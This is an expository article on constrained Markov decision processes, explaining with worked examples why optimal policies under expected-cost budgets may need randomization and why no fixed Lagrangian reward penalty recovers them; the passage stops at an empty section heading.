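# Randomized optimal policies in constrained Markov decision processes and why no fixed reward penalty recovers them

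## Constrained decision problems, fixed penalties and a two-action example

A constrained Markov decision process models repeated choice under uncertainty, where an agent tries to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost within a budget. The cost might be energy, delay or the risk of a collision. The model has a long history in stochastic control and operations research. Gan and Mandal (2026) note in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that it remains central to safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error under restrictions on harm.

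A common shortcut replaces the budget with a fixed penalty for each unit of cost. The agent then maximizes a single quantity, reward minus penalty times cost, so the standard methods for single-objective problems apply. This shortcut fails even in a problem with one decision and two actions.

Action 1 gives reward 1 and cost 1, and action 2 gives neither. Expected cost may be at most 0.3. The agent chooses the probability p of taking action 1, which equals both its expected reward and its expected cost. The best choice is therefore p = 0.3, for an expected reward of 0.3. The only deterministic policies are p = 1, which violates the cost limit, and p = 0, which gives no reward.

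If a fixed penalty λ replaces the budget, action 1 is worth 1 − λ and action 2 is worth 0, so the expected penalized reward is p(1 − λ). This is linear in p, so it is maximized only at p = 0 or p = 1, unless λ = 1, when every p gives the same value.

| Penalty λ | Worth of action 1 | Best p | Expected reward | Expected cost (budget 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | any | p | p |
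| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning λ more finely does not help, because the expected cost jumps from 1 to 0 between λ = 0.99 and λ = 1.01. At exactly λ = 1, every policy maximizes the penalized objective, including p = 0.3 and the policy that exceeds the cost limit the most. Singling out p = 0.3 requires a further term to break the tie, which some recent training methods add.

This problem is a slightly modified version of one that Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use to test learning algorithms in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. They call it a constrained bandit, where a bandit is a decision problem with no states to move between. In their version, action 2 earns 1 unit of "constraint reward", action 1 earns none, and the expected amount must be at least 0.7. The optimal policy is the same because taking action 2 at least 70% of the time means taking action 1 at most 30% of the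 time.

### States, policies and budgets

Most problems of interest last longer than one step. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An MDP is finite if it has finitely many states and actions. The two-action problem is an MDP with one state and one step.

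A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it can depend on the whole history and can be randomized. A stationary policy chooses actions with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and randomized if it gives positive probability to more than one action in some state. A mixture policy draws one of several policies at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. In the two-action problem, mixture and randomized policies are equivalent because there is only one choice to make. Over a longer episode they differ, because a randomized policy makes a new draw at every step.

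There are two usual ways to add up reward over an unlimited future. The discounted criterion gives less weight to later steps,

V_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where π is the policy, the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, and the expectation E covers the draw of the starting state, the transitions and any randomness in the policy. The average criterion takes the expected reward per step in the long run. Where episodes have a fixed length, a plain expected sum will do.

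Constrained problems are easier to work with under discounting than under average cost, which requires an extra condition, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out. The usual condition is that the MDP is unichain, meaning that under every deterministic policy there is a single group of states to which the process keeps returning, plus perhaps some that it eventually leaves for good. Without such a condition, a single long-run average can still be optimized without randomization or memory. With several, a policy may need both even to come close to the best trade-offs, as Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2014) proved in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives*. They also found an error in earlier work that had claimed memory was unnecessary.

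A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget B. Writing V_c(π) for the expected cost, summed in the same way as reward, the problem is to

maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ B.

The problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. The maximum is over all policies, including those with memory, but under discounting, stationary policies are enough.

To turn the constraint into a penalty, one forms the Lagrangian

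L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − B), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed multiplier λ, the term λB does not depend on the policy, so a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian also maximizes V_r(π) − λV_c(π). If reward and cost share a discount factor, this difference is the value of π under the single reward function r − λc. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this identity as the basis of Lagrangian methods. A fixed penalty thus turns a constrained MDP into an ordinary one with altered rewards.

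In the two-action problem the Lagrangian is (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ, which equals 0.3 for every p when λ = 1. Lu and colleagues warn that the maximizer at a given multiplier may not be unique, and this is an extreme case in which every p is a maximizer.

### Why an ordinary MDP does not need randomness

Suppose the agent knew, for every state s, the largest expected discounted reward v*(s) obtainable from there on. Taking action a now and acting optimally ever after would then be worth

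r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v*(s′),

with the sum running over next states s′. An agent that randomizes in s gets a weighted average of these worths over its actions, and an average never exceeds its largest term. It loses nothing by putting all the probability on one of the best actions.

That argument covers a single step. *2. The Fundamental Theorem*, from the RL Theory lecture notes, proves the result for the whole future. Let v(s) be the best value that stationary policies can achieve from s, and let π be a stationary policy that takes, in every state, an action that would be best if the value from the next state onward were v. Following π for one step and then collecting v yields at least v in every state. The same holds for two steps, because a better continuation never lowers the value of the step before it, and likewise for any number of steps. Each additional step multiplies the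 weight on the assumed continuation by γ, so in the limit only the value of π remains. That value is at least v, and because π is stationary, it cannot exceed v.

Policies with memory do no better than stationary ones. For any policy with memory and any starting distribution, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure (the discounted share of time spent on each state-action pair) and therefore the same expected reward. With finitely many actions, every state has a best action, and any fixed rule for breaking ties gives a deterministic optimal policy. Ties are common, since duplicating an optimal action creates one, and randomizing among tied actions is also optimal. But a deterministic optimal policy always exists, and the same one is optimal from every starting state.

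Likewise, for any λ, an MDP with reward r − λc has a deterministic policy that maximizes the penalized reward. This is the main step in the general argument against fixed penalties.

The averaging step fails when there is a budget, because each action then has both a reward and a cost, and there may be no action that is best on both. In the two-action problem, the (reward, cost) pairs are (1, 1) and (0, 0). An average of the two can stay within a budget that (1, 1) exceeds and still give more reward than (0, 0).

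Adding a constraint can also leave a problem without a single policy that is best from every start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a two-state example, restated here in terms of cost. In the left state the agent can stay, with no reward or cost, or move right, with reward 1 and cost 1. In the right state it can only stay, with reward 1 and cost −1. The budget is 0 and only the first step counts. If the process starts on the left with probability β, and β is above one half, the best policy moves right with probability (1 − β)/β, which is two thirds for β = 0.6 and one quarter for β = 0.8. The best policy in the left state therefore depends on how likely the process was to start in the right state.

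### A budget for the average run

In this example, runs starting on the right offset the cost of runs starting on the left. The policy satisfies its constraint even though any run in which the agent moves right has cost 1, against a budget of 0. V_c(π) is an expectation over runs, so keeping it below B does little to limit the cost of any particular run.

In the two-action problem, three runs in ten under the optimal policy have a cost of 1, more than three times the budget of 0.3, and the other seven have a cost of 0. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that keeps every policy it tries during training within an expected-cost budget d. They state that this constraint is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d", and that in practice one can only estimate the expected cost, by averaging over a finite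 number of runs.

Whether an average is good enough depends on who bears the consequences. Brázdil and colleagues imagine a file-hosting service where a user has a 20% chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB per second. The expected speed, 416 kB per second, is a sensible measure for the operator, who serves many users. But no user downloads at that speed, and four in five get less than a twentieth of it.

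The alternative is to require that cost stay within the budget with probability one. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, compare the two requirements in a small MDP. At each step the agent either goes left, which gives one unit of reward and one of damage, or goes right, which ends the episode. If expected damage may be at most c, the best stationary policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6. Damage then averages exactly 5, but by direct calculation it exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes and exceeds 10 in more than one in eight.

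If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. It also earns 5, and does so in every run. It requires a count of the damage so far, because a stationary policy with any chance of going left has some chance of going left six times. The only stationary policy that meets the every-run constraint goes right at once and earns nothing. The counting policy also meets the expected budget, so memory can replace randomness in this MDP, but not in the two-action problem, where the agent makes a single choice and has no history to remember.

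Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven common forms of constraint, including intermediate ones such as limits on expected cost at each step and on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Another option is to keep the expected-cost constraint but tighten the budget. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape* (2021) suggests subtracting three standard deviations of the cost per run, which would leave at most a 0.1% chance of an overrun if costs followed a normal distribution. This only works when the budget is large compared with the spread. In the two-action problem, the optimal policy's cost has a standard deviation of about 0.46, so the reduced budget would be negative.

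Gan and Mandal still constrain an expectation, but they require the bound to hold after every history the agent might reach. They object that the standard constraint applies only from the start, so low early costs can offset high later ones. For example, a robot that has just entered a narrow passage full of people should have a low expected risk of collision from that moment on, even if the average deployment is safe. Under this stricter requirement, stationary policies, which suffice for a standard constrained MDP, can be strictly worse than policies with memory. Even finding a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Gan and Mandal give an efficient algorithm for finding policies with memory, though the resulting policy may exceed each bound by a small chosen tolerance.

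Randomization is unnecessary when the budget must hold on every run. Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state and show that each action then has a minimum budget below which it is unsafe. A policy meets the constraint exactly when it never takes an action whose minimum exceeds the remaining budget. Removing those actions leaves an ordinary MDP, in which a deterministic policy is optimal. For the two-action problem with an every-run budget of 0.3, that policy takes action 2 and earns nothing.

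## Why an optimal constrained policy may have to randomize (1960s to 1990s)

Under an every-run budget, the agent can rule out unsafe actions one at a time and solve what remains as an ordinary MDP. This does not work for a budget on expected cost, because whether an action keeps the agent within budget depends on how often the agent takes it and on the costs incurred elsewhere. Feinberg and Shwartz, in their *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, note that dynamic programming, the usual state-by-state method, generally cannot solve constrained problems directly. Linear programming suits them better, because it maximizes a linear function of several variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, and an extra budget is one more inequality.

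Researchers began applying linear programming to MDPs in 1960, at first without budgets. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, credits D'Epenoux with the program for discounted reward, and De Ghellinck and Manne with programs for average reward. Cyrus Derman of Columbia University applied the method to several control problems in *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962). Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, showed that problems with a finite number of steps are linear programs too. They pointed out that the method can therefore handle many side constraints, which would be difficult for dynamic programming. Kallenberg dates the study of constrained MDPs from a chapter of Derman's 1970 textbook, five years after Derman and Klein made this observation.

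### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Expected reward is not linear in the policy's action probabilities, so they cannot serve as the variables of such a program. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 and burns 1 unit of fuel in every step it runs, and the agent can shut it down for good at any step. With a discount factor of 0.9, running it forever is worth 10 and shutting it down at once is worth 0. Running it with probability q at each step is worth q/(1 − 0.9q). For q = 1/2 this is about 0.91, far below the halfway value of 5, because an early shutdown forfeits all later reward.

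The problem becomes linear if one describes a policy by how it divides its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where t runs over the steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each entry adds up the chances that the agent is in state s and takes action a, with less weight on later steps, and the factor 1 − γ makes all the entries sum to 1. Expected reward and expected cost are then

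(1 − γ) V_r(π) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) and (1 − γ) V_c(π) = Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a),

with the sums running over all state-action pairs. The rewards and costs are fixed numbers, so both expressions are linear in μ.

Not every set of shares is possible, since an agent can only spend time in states that it starts in or reaches. If ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, the full linear program is to

maximize Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

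subject to

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a) for every state s′,

Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) B,

μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

For each state s′, an equation sets the share of time spent there equal to the part due to starting there plus the part due to arriving from any state. If there are several budgets, each has its own cost inequality. For average reward, Kallenberg gives a version in which the starting term disappears, γ becomes 1, the shares must sum to 1 and the right-hand side of the budget inequality is B itself.

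Suppose the machine may burn at most 5 units of fuel, discounted in the same way as reward. The three variables are the shares of time spent running the machine, shutting it down, and with it off. The fuel limit caps the running share at 0.5, and the best solution reaches that cap because only running earns reward. The balance equation for the "on" state then makes the total share spent there 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which leaves 0.05 for shutting down and 0.45 for being off.

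### Why stationary policies are enough

The solution of the program is a list of shares, and the agent needs a rule for choosing actions. Dividing each share by the total for its state gives one:

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σₐ′ μ(s, a′).

The agent never visits a state whose total is zero, so any choice works there. The rule for the machine is to keep running with probability 0.5/0.55 = 10/11. Substituting q = 10/11 into q/(1 − 0.9q) gives 5, as required.

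*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that this always works, starting from any policy at all, including one with memory. Let μ be that policy's occupancy measure and let d(s) be the total share of time it spends in s. The chance of being in s′ at the next step depends only on the current state and action, however the policy chose that action, so μ satisfies the balance equations. Now define π by the division above and replace μ(s, a) with d(s) π(a | s). The equations become

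d(s′) = (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σₛ d(s) P_π(s′ | s),

where P_π(s′ | s) is the probability that the stationary policy π moves the process from s to s′.

The state shares of π also satisfy these equations, so it remains to show that the solution is unique. The difference e between two solutions would satisfy e(s′) = γ Σₛ e(s) P_π(s′ | s). Applying P_π cannot increase the sum of the absolute values of e, so that sum would be at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the sum is zero and the two solutions are equal. The stationary policy therefore matches the original policy in the share of time it spends in each state, how often it takes each action there, and its expected reward and cost.

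So memory gives a policy no advantage under a discounted budget. The argument assumes only that μ satisfies the balance equations and that its shares are not negative, so it also shows that every feasible point of the program is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy within budget. Solving the program therefore solves the constrained MDP exactly.

### How a budget creates randomized corners

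Without the budget, the possible occupancy measures form a region with flat sides, like a polygon but usually in many more dimensions. A corner is a point of the region that is not halfway between two other points in it. A linear function on this region always reaches its maximum at a corner, though it may also do so at other points.

The corners are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. To see that a deterministic policy gives a corner, suppose its occupancy measure were halfway between two others. Shares cannot be negative, so both of the others would have to be zero wherever this one is zero. Their policies would then choose the same action as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, so all three measures would be equal.

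The converse follows from counting positive entries. If a point has more positive entries than there are equations, those entries can be changed in some direction that leaves every equation intact. A small enough step in that direction or its opposite keeps them positive, so the point is halfway between two others and is not a corner. If a policy visits n states, only n equations matter, because the equation for an unvisited state reduces to 0 = 0. A corner therefore has at most n positive entries. Each visited state needs at least one, so each has exactly one, and the policy is deterministic.

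A budget cuts off part of this region. It removes the corners for deterministic policies that exceed it, and new corners appear where the cut crosses the edges. For the machine, the region is a line segment. One end is "run forever", with shares of 1, 0 and 0 for running, shutting down and being off. The other end is "shut down at once", with shares of 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The fuel budget cuts the segment at its midpoint, where the shares are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45. That point is the optimum, and no deterministic policy has those shares.

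Whether the agent must randomize depends on where the budget constraint cuts the set of policies. If the best policy without a budget is already within budget, it remains optimal. If the cut passes through the corner for the best deterministic policy within budget, that policy may still be optimal. Otherwise the optimum can be on an edge between two deterministic policies, one over budget and one under it. With a fuel budget of 10 or more, the optimal policy runs the machine forever, and with a budget of 0 it shuts the machine down at once. For any budget in between, the optimal stationary policy is randomized.

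### At most one extra action for each budget

The same count limits how much randomization K budgets can require. Adding a variable for the unspent amount turns each budget into an equation. There are then n + K equations that matter, so a corner has at most n + K positive variables. Since n of them are needed to give each visited state an action, at most K are left for additional actions. The policy may randomize between two actions in each of K states, or among K + 1 actions in a single state, but it never needs to randomize in more than K states.

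If the policy doesn't spend all of a budget, the unspent amount is itself one of the positive variables, so that budget does not require an extra action. The number of budgets the policy exhausts is therefore a tighter bound on the number of extra actions. A problem with a million states and one budget has an optimal policy that is deterministic in all but at most one state.

Keith Ross proved the bound of K randomized states for long-run averages in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989), where he also considered policies that use memory instead of randomization. For discounted reward, Feinberg and Shwartz showed in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that the corresponding bound on extra actions holds even with countably infinitely many states. Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999)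 works out which occupancy measures are achievable, reduces the finite problem to a linear program and connects it to Lagrangian methods. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* takes the bound from the third chapter of that book, which is a fair reference for the result, although Ross had published his version a decade earlier.

The bound limits the number of states in which the agent randomizes, not how often it does so. The stationary policy for the machine randomizes at every step until it shuts the machine down, eleven times on average. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* points out that a randomized stationary policy may need infinitely many random choices. Its algorithm finds other optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits how often the agent randomizes in any one run.

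A mixture policy makes only one random choice, at the start. The machine's optimum is halfway between its two deterministic corners, so the agent can toss a fair coin and either run the machine forever or shut it down. This gives the same expected reward and fuel use as running with probability 10/11 at each step. The probabilities differ because the coin decides the whole run, while the 10/11 applies to a single step. With K budgets, a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is enough. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) extended this result to undiscounted total costs in models with continuous states and actions, under mild conditions and with nonnegative costs.

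### Long-run averages and the unichain condition

Ross assumed that the MDP is unichain. This matters because the average-reward program does not include the starting state. The start has no effect on long-run averages if the process can end up in only one group of recurring states. But if there are several such groups, the program can divide time among them in proportions that no policy could achieve from the actual start.

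Derman proved in his 1970 book that stationary policies suffice in the unichain case. In *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972), Derman and Veinott gave an algorithm that does not need the unichain assumption, using a technique for breaking a large linear program into smaller ones. Kallenberg credits the solution of the general case to his own work with Arie Hordijk, published between 1980 and 1984. Their program has a second set of variables that tie the long-run shares to the starting distribution. The general case could already be computed before their work, but they proved that it may require a nonstationary policy.

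In one of Kallenberg's examples, no stationary policy is optimal. The process starts in state 1 with probability 1/4, in state 2 with probability 3/16 and in state 3 with probability 9/16. From state 1, the agent moves to state 2 or state 3. State 2 gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent can't leave it. State 3 gives no reward, and the agent can stay there or move to state 2. The expected share of time in state 2 must be at least 1/4 and at most 1/2.

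Kallenberg's policy achieves the best possible average reward, one half. It always moves from state 1 to state 2. If the process starts in state 3, the policy moves it to state 2 with probability 1/9 at the first step and never at later steps. The probability of ending in state 2 is then 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/16 = 1/2. A stationary policy cannot stop after one attempt. If it has any chance of leaving state 3, it eventually will, and in the long run the process spends all its time in state 2. If it never leaves, it can earn at most 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The agent therefore has to keep track of time as well as randomize. Brázdil and colleagues later proved a more general version of this result for problems with several long-run averages.

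Here, a corner does not always correspond to a deterministic policy. Kallenberg gives an unconstrained three-state problem in which an optimal corner of the larger program corresponds to a randomized policy, although a deterministic policy is also optimal. His general method for constrained problems also has to list every deterministic policy, and he calls the amount of calculation prohibitive. These difficulties do not arise under discounting or when the MDP is unichain, but checking whether an MDP is unichain is an NP-complete problem, meaning that no efficient method for it is known.

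### The left/right example as a linear program

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example that can be solved by hand. Moving from left to right has reward 1 and cost 1, staying on the left has reward 0 and cost 0, and starting on the right has reward 1 and cost −1. The cost budget is 0. Only the first step counts, so the occupancy measure is the probability of each state-action pair at that step.

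Suppose the process starts on the left with probability 0.8. Let x be the probability of starting on the left and staying, y the probability of starting on the left and moving, and z the probability of starting on the right. The program maximizes y + z subject to x + y = 0.8, z = 0.2 and the budget constraint y − z ≤ 0. The budget limits y to 0.2, so x = 0.6. In the left state the agent stays with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and its expected reward is 0.4.

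The two deterministic policies are always staying, which has a reward of 0.2 and a cost of −0.2, below the budget, and always moving, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.6, over the budget. Randomizing doubles the reward the agent can get within the budget. The solution has three positive variables for two states, one more than a deterministic policy would have, and a single budget never requires more than one extra.

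The gain from randomizing depends on the starting distribution:

| Probability of starting on the left | Best probability of staying there | Expected reward | Best deterministic reward within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 3/4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With fewer starts on the right, there is less credit to offset moves from the left, and it is spread over more left starts. In the first row, the credit covers a move from every left start, so the cut passes through a deterministic corner. In the last row, there is no credit, so the agent has to stay.

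A policy computed for one starting distribution can therefore fail under another. The policy computed for a 0.6 probability of starting on the left moves right two times in three. If that probability is actually 0.8, the policy's expected cost is 0.33 against a budget of 0. Using the policy for 0.8 when the true probability is 0.6 keeps to the budget but earns 0.55 instead of 0.8. The agent cannot tell from the left state which policy is correct, so Kallenberg, like most of the literature, treats the starting distribution as part of the problem.

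### Haviv's example and Bellman's principle

In an ordinary MDP, an optimal policy remains optimal from every state the process reaches. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and dynamic programming relies on it. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the only optimal policy for a constrained problem can violate this principle.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) sets out his example in full. The process starts in state x and moves with equal probability to state y or to chain 1, a group of states that it never leaves. In y the agent chooses action a, which leads to chain 2, or action b, which leads to chain 3. The process never leaves these chains either. Each chain contains some bad states, and the expected long-run share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125.

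| Chain | How the process gets there | Share of time in bad states | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | by chance from x | 0.2 | $0 |
| 2 | action a in y | 0.05 | $10 |
| 3 | action b in y | 0.1 | $20 |

Starting from x, action a gives an expected share of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, which is exactly the limit. Action b would give 0.15, so any probability of choosing it would break the limit, and always taking a is the only feasible policy. But if the process started in y, action b would give a share of 0.1, which satisfies the constraint, and would earn twice as much as a. The best action in y thus depends on whether the process started there or arrived from x. The optimal policy is deterministic in both cases, so randomization does not cause this difference from ordinary MDPs.

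Chong and colleagues recover a form of the principle by changing the constraint along the way. Runs that end in chain 1 exceed the limit by 0.075 and are as likely as runs that reach y, so the runs through y must stay 0.075 below the limit to compensate. This leaves a limit of 0.05 in y, under which a is the best action. In general, a policy that is optimal from x is also optimal from any state it can reach, provided the constraint there accounts for how much of the limit the policy uses on the other branches.

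They doubt that this would have satisfied Haviv. An agent in y knows that it will never enter chain 1, yet what happens in chain 1 is the only reason it may not take action b. The adjustment can also make the limit far too loose in states that the process seldom reaches. Suppose chain 1 had a bad share of only 0.1 and the process went there nine times in ten. The limit in y would then be 0.35, nearly three times the original, because the small unused allowance from each of the many runs in chain 1 would go to the few runs that reach y.

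Haviv's example requires separate chains, because in a unichain MDP the long-run averages are the same from every starting state. With discounting, early steps count, so the best action can depend on the starting state regardless of the chain structure, as it does in the left/right example.

Haviv preferred a constraint on each run. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) had already studied this version, which requires the long-run average cost to stay within the limit with probability one. It showed that whenever some policy meets such a constraint, a stationary policy comes as close as desired to the best reward. The constraint is consistent with Bellman's principle, because a policy that keeps almost every run from x within the limit also does so for almost every run that passes through y, and a low cost on one branch cannot offset a high cost on another.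 But some problems no longer have a solution. In Haviv's example, half of all runs from x end in chain 1, where the bad share is 0.2 whatever the agent does, so no policy starting from x can meet a limit of 0.125 on every run.

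## What each fixed penalty selects and what it misses (from 1985)

In the linear program, a budget cuts the region of occupancy measures and can leave the optimum on an edge between two corners that represent deterministic policies. A fixed penalty changes only the direction in which the agent maximizes. The region keeps its original corners, so at least one deterministic policy is always optimal for the penalized reward. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) solved problems with one budget by combining two deterministic policies, one over budget and one under it. Engineers still use this solution.

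### Four policies and a budget of 6

Suppose an agent makes a single decision among four actions, so each action is a deterministic policy. Written as (cost, reward), the four are (0, 0), (4, 6), (6, 6.5) and (10, 9), and expected cost may be at most 6. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost they are worth 0, 6 − 4λ, 6.5 − 6λ and 9 − 10λ. The agent takes whichever is worth most:

| Penalty λ | Policy selected (cost, reward) | Against a budget of 6 |
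|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | (10, 9) | 4 over |
| between 0.5 and 1.5 | (4, 6) | 2 unspent |
| above 1.5 | (0, 0) | 6 unspent |

No penalty selects (6, 6.5), although it is the best deterministic policy within the budget and uses the full budget. It beats (4, 6) only when the penalty is below 0.25 and (10, 9) only when the penalty is above 0.625.

Randomizing does better still. Choosing (4, 6) with probability 2/3 and (10, 9) with probability 1/3 costs 6 on average and earns 7.

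On a graph with cost along the bottom and reward up the side, the four actions and all their mixtures fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 6) and (10, 9). Maximizing reward minus λ times cost means sliding a line of slope λ upward until it is about to leave the triangle. The last point it touches is a corner, unless λ equals the slope of an upper edge, when it touches that whole edge. The two upper edges have slopes 1.5 and 0.5, which are the penalties at which the selected policy changes. The point (6, 6.5) is inside the triangle, half a unit below the upper edge, so the line always passes it before reaching the last point it touches, and no penalty selects it.

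At λ = 0.5, (4, 6) and (10, 9) are both worth 4. Every mixture of them is also worth 4, including the one that solves the constrained problem. A method that picks one best action in each state returns (4, 6) or (10, 9), depending on how it breaks the tie.

### The dual function and its kink

The dual function gives the largest value of the Lagrangian for each λ:

d(λ) = max over π of [ V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − B) ].

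For any one policy, the expression in brackets is a straight line in λ. It starts at the policy's reward, and its slope is B − V_c(π), the unspent part of the budget. The line therefore falls if the policy is over budget and rises if it is under. The four policies in the example give the lines 6λ, 6 + 2λ, 6.5 and 9 − 4λ, and d follows whichever is highest:

```
d(λ)
 12 |                                        *
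    |
 11 |
    |                                   *
 10 |
    |
  9 |*                             *
    |                         *
  8 |     *              *
    |               *
  7 |          *
    +-------------------------------------------
     0        0.5        1        1.5        2   λ
```

The lowest point is at λ = 0.5, so the critical multiplier λ* is 0.5. The height there is 7, which equals the reward of the best mixture because constrained MDPs of this kind have no duality gap.

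The slope jumps from −4 to 2 at this point because the selected policy changes from one that is 4 over budget to one that is 2 under it. A policy that uses exactly the budget contributes a horizontal line. The line for (6, 6.5) has height 6.5, which is below the kink, so it never affects d.

### Penalties below, above and at the critical multiplier

The same thing happens in any finite MDP with one budget, either with discounting or with long-run averages in a unichain MDP. Suppose that

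- the budget binds, meaning that every policy that maximizes reward alone costs more than B;
- some policy costs less than B;
- the dual function has a single lowest point, λ*.

Then:

- For λ < λ*, every policy that maximizes the penalized reward breaks the budget.
- For λ > λ*, every policy that maximizes the penalized reward costs less than B and earns less than the constrained optimum.
- At λ = λ*, every constrained optimum maximizes the penalized reward, but so do a deterministic policy that costs more than B and another that costs less.

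To prove this, let π maximize the penalized reward at some λ other than λ*. The Lagrangian value of π at λ* cannot exceed the maximum there, so

d(λ*) ≥ V_r(π) − λ* (V_c(π) − B) = d(λ) − (λ* − λ)(V_c(π) − B).

Since d is lowest only at λ*, d(λ) is greater than d(λ*). The inequality can then hold only if (λ* − λ)(V_c(π) − B) is positive. The cost of π must therefore be above B if λ is below λ*, and below B if λ is above λ*.

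A policy selected by a penalty above λ* is also suboptimal. It costs less than B, so by assumption it does not maximize reward when cost is ignored. The agent could instead follow a reward-maximizing policy with some small probability and the selected policy otherwise. This mixture has a higher expected reward and, if the probability is small enough, stays within budget.

The function d is the maximum of finitely many lines, one for each deterministic policy. It falls just before λ* and rises just after, so a falling line and a rising line meet at λ*, at height d(λ*). The falling line belongs to a policy with expected cost above B, and the rising line belongs to one with expected cost below B. A mixture of the two policies with expected cost exactly B has the same Lagrangian value at λ* as each of them. Its penalty term is zero, so its reward equals d(λ*).

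No policy within budget can earn more, because for any such policy

V_r(π) ≤ V_r(π) − λ* (V_c(π) − B) ≤ d(λ*).

The mixture is therefore optimal. Any other optimal policy for the constrained problem also attains d(λ*). Both inequalities are then equalities for that policy, so it also maximizes the penalized reward at λ*.

Beutler and Ross proved the main parts of this for long-run averages. They showed that neither the cost nor the reward of the selected policy can rise as λ grows. They also showed that a stationary policy solves the constrained problem if its cost is exactly B and it maximizes the penalized reward for some λ ≥ 0. This condition applies to randomized policies too, which they needed because often no deterministic policy meets it.

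### Budgets that a fixed penalty can meet

If the budget in the four-policy example is 4 instead of 6, the lines become 4λ, 6, 6.5 − 2λ and 9 − 6λ. The dual function is then flat at 6 between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, so λ* is no longer unique. The deterministic policy (4, 6) is optimal, and any penalty strictly between 0.5 and 1.5 selects it. Similarly, whenever the budget equals the cost of a deterministic policy at a corner of the upper boundary, that policy is optimal, and any penalty strictly between the slopes of the two edges that meet there selects it.

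A deterministic policy can also lie partway along an edge. If the example had a fifth action at (7, 7.5), it would be optimal for a budget of 7, but it would maximize the penalized reward only at λ = 0.5, where it would tie with (4, 6) and (10, 9).

*Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors* (2026), a paper on when roadside radio units can switch off to save energy, describes Beutler and Ross as showing that a deterministic policy is optimal only if the constraint is met exactly at a vertex. For a binding budget, this is correct except in cases like (7, 7.5). A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies and therefore finitely many vertices, so a fixed penalty can single out the optimum for only finitely many binding budgets.

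Beutler and Ross allowed a continuous range of actions, in which case the boundary can be curved and a fixed penalty can select the constrained optimum alone. For example, suppose the agent chooses one number a between 0 and 1, with reward a and cost a². For a penalty λ of at least 1/2, the penalized reward a − λa² is largest at a = 1/(2λ). With a budget of 0.25, the best choice is a = 0.5, and a penalty of 1 selects only that choice. Fixed penalties fail because of the boundary's straight edges, which a finite MDP always has unless a single policy is best at every penalty.

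The curved example also shows why some policy should have a cost strictly below the budget. With a budget of 0, only a = 0 is feasible, but a penalty of λ selects a = 1/(2λ), which is positive however large λ is. Beutler and Ross noted that such cases exist and that the Lagrangian approach cannot handle them. With finitely many actions, a large enough penalty does work when the budget equals the lowest possible cost. In the four-policy example with a budget of 0, any penalty above 1.5 selects (0, 0).

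### Finding the two policies and their weights

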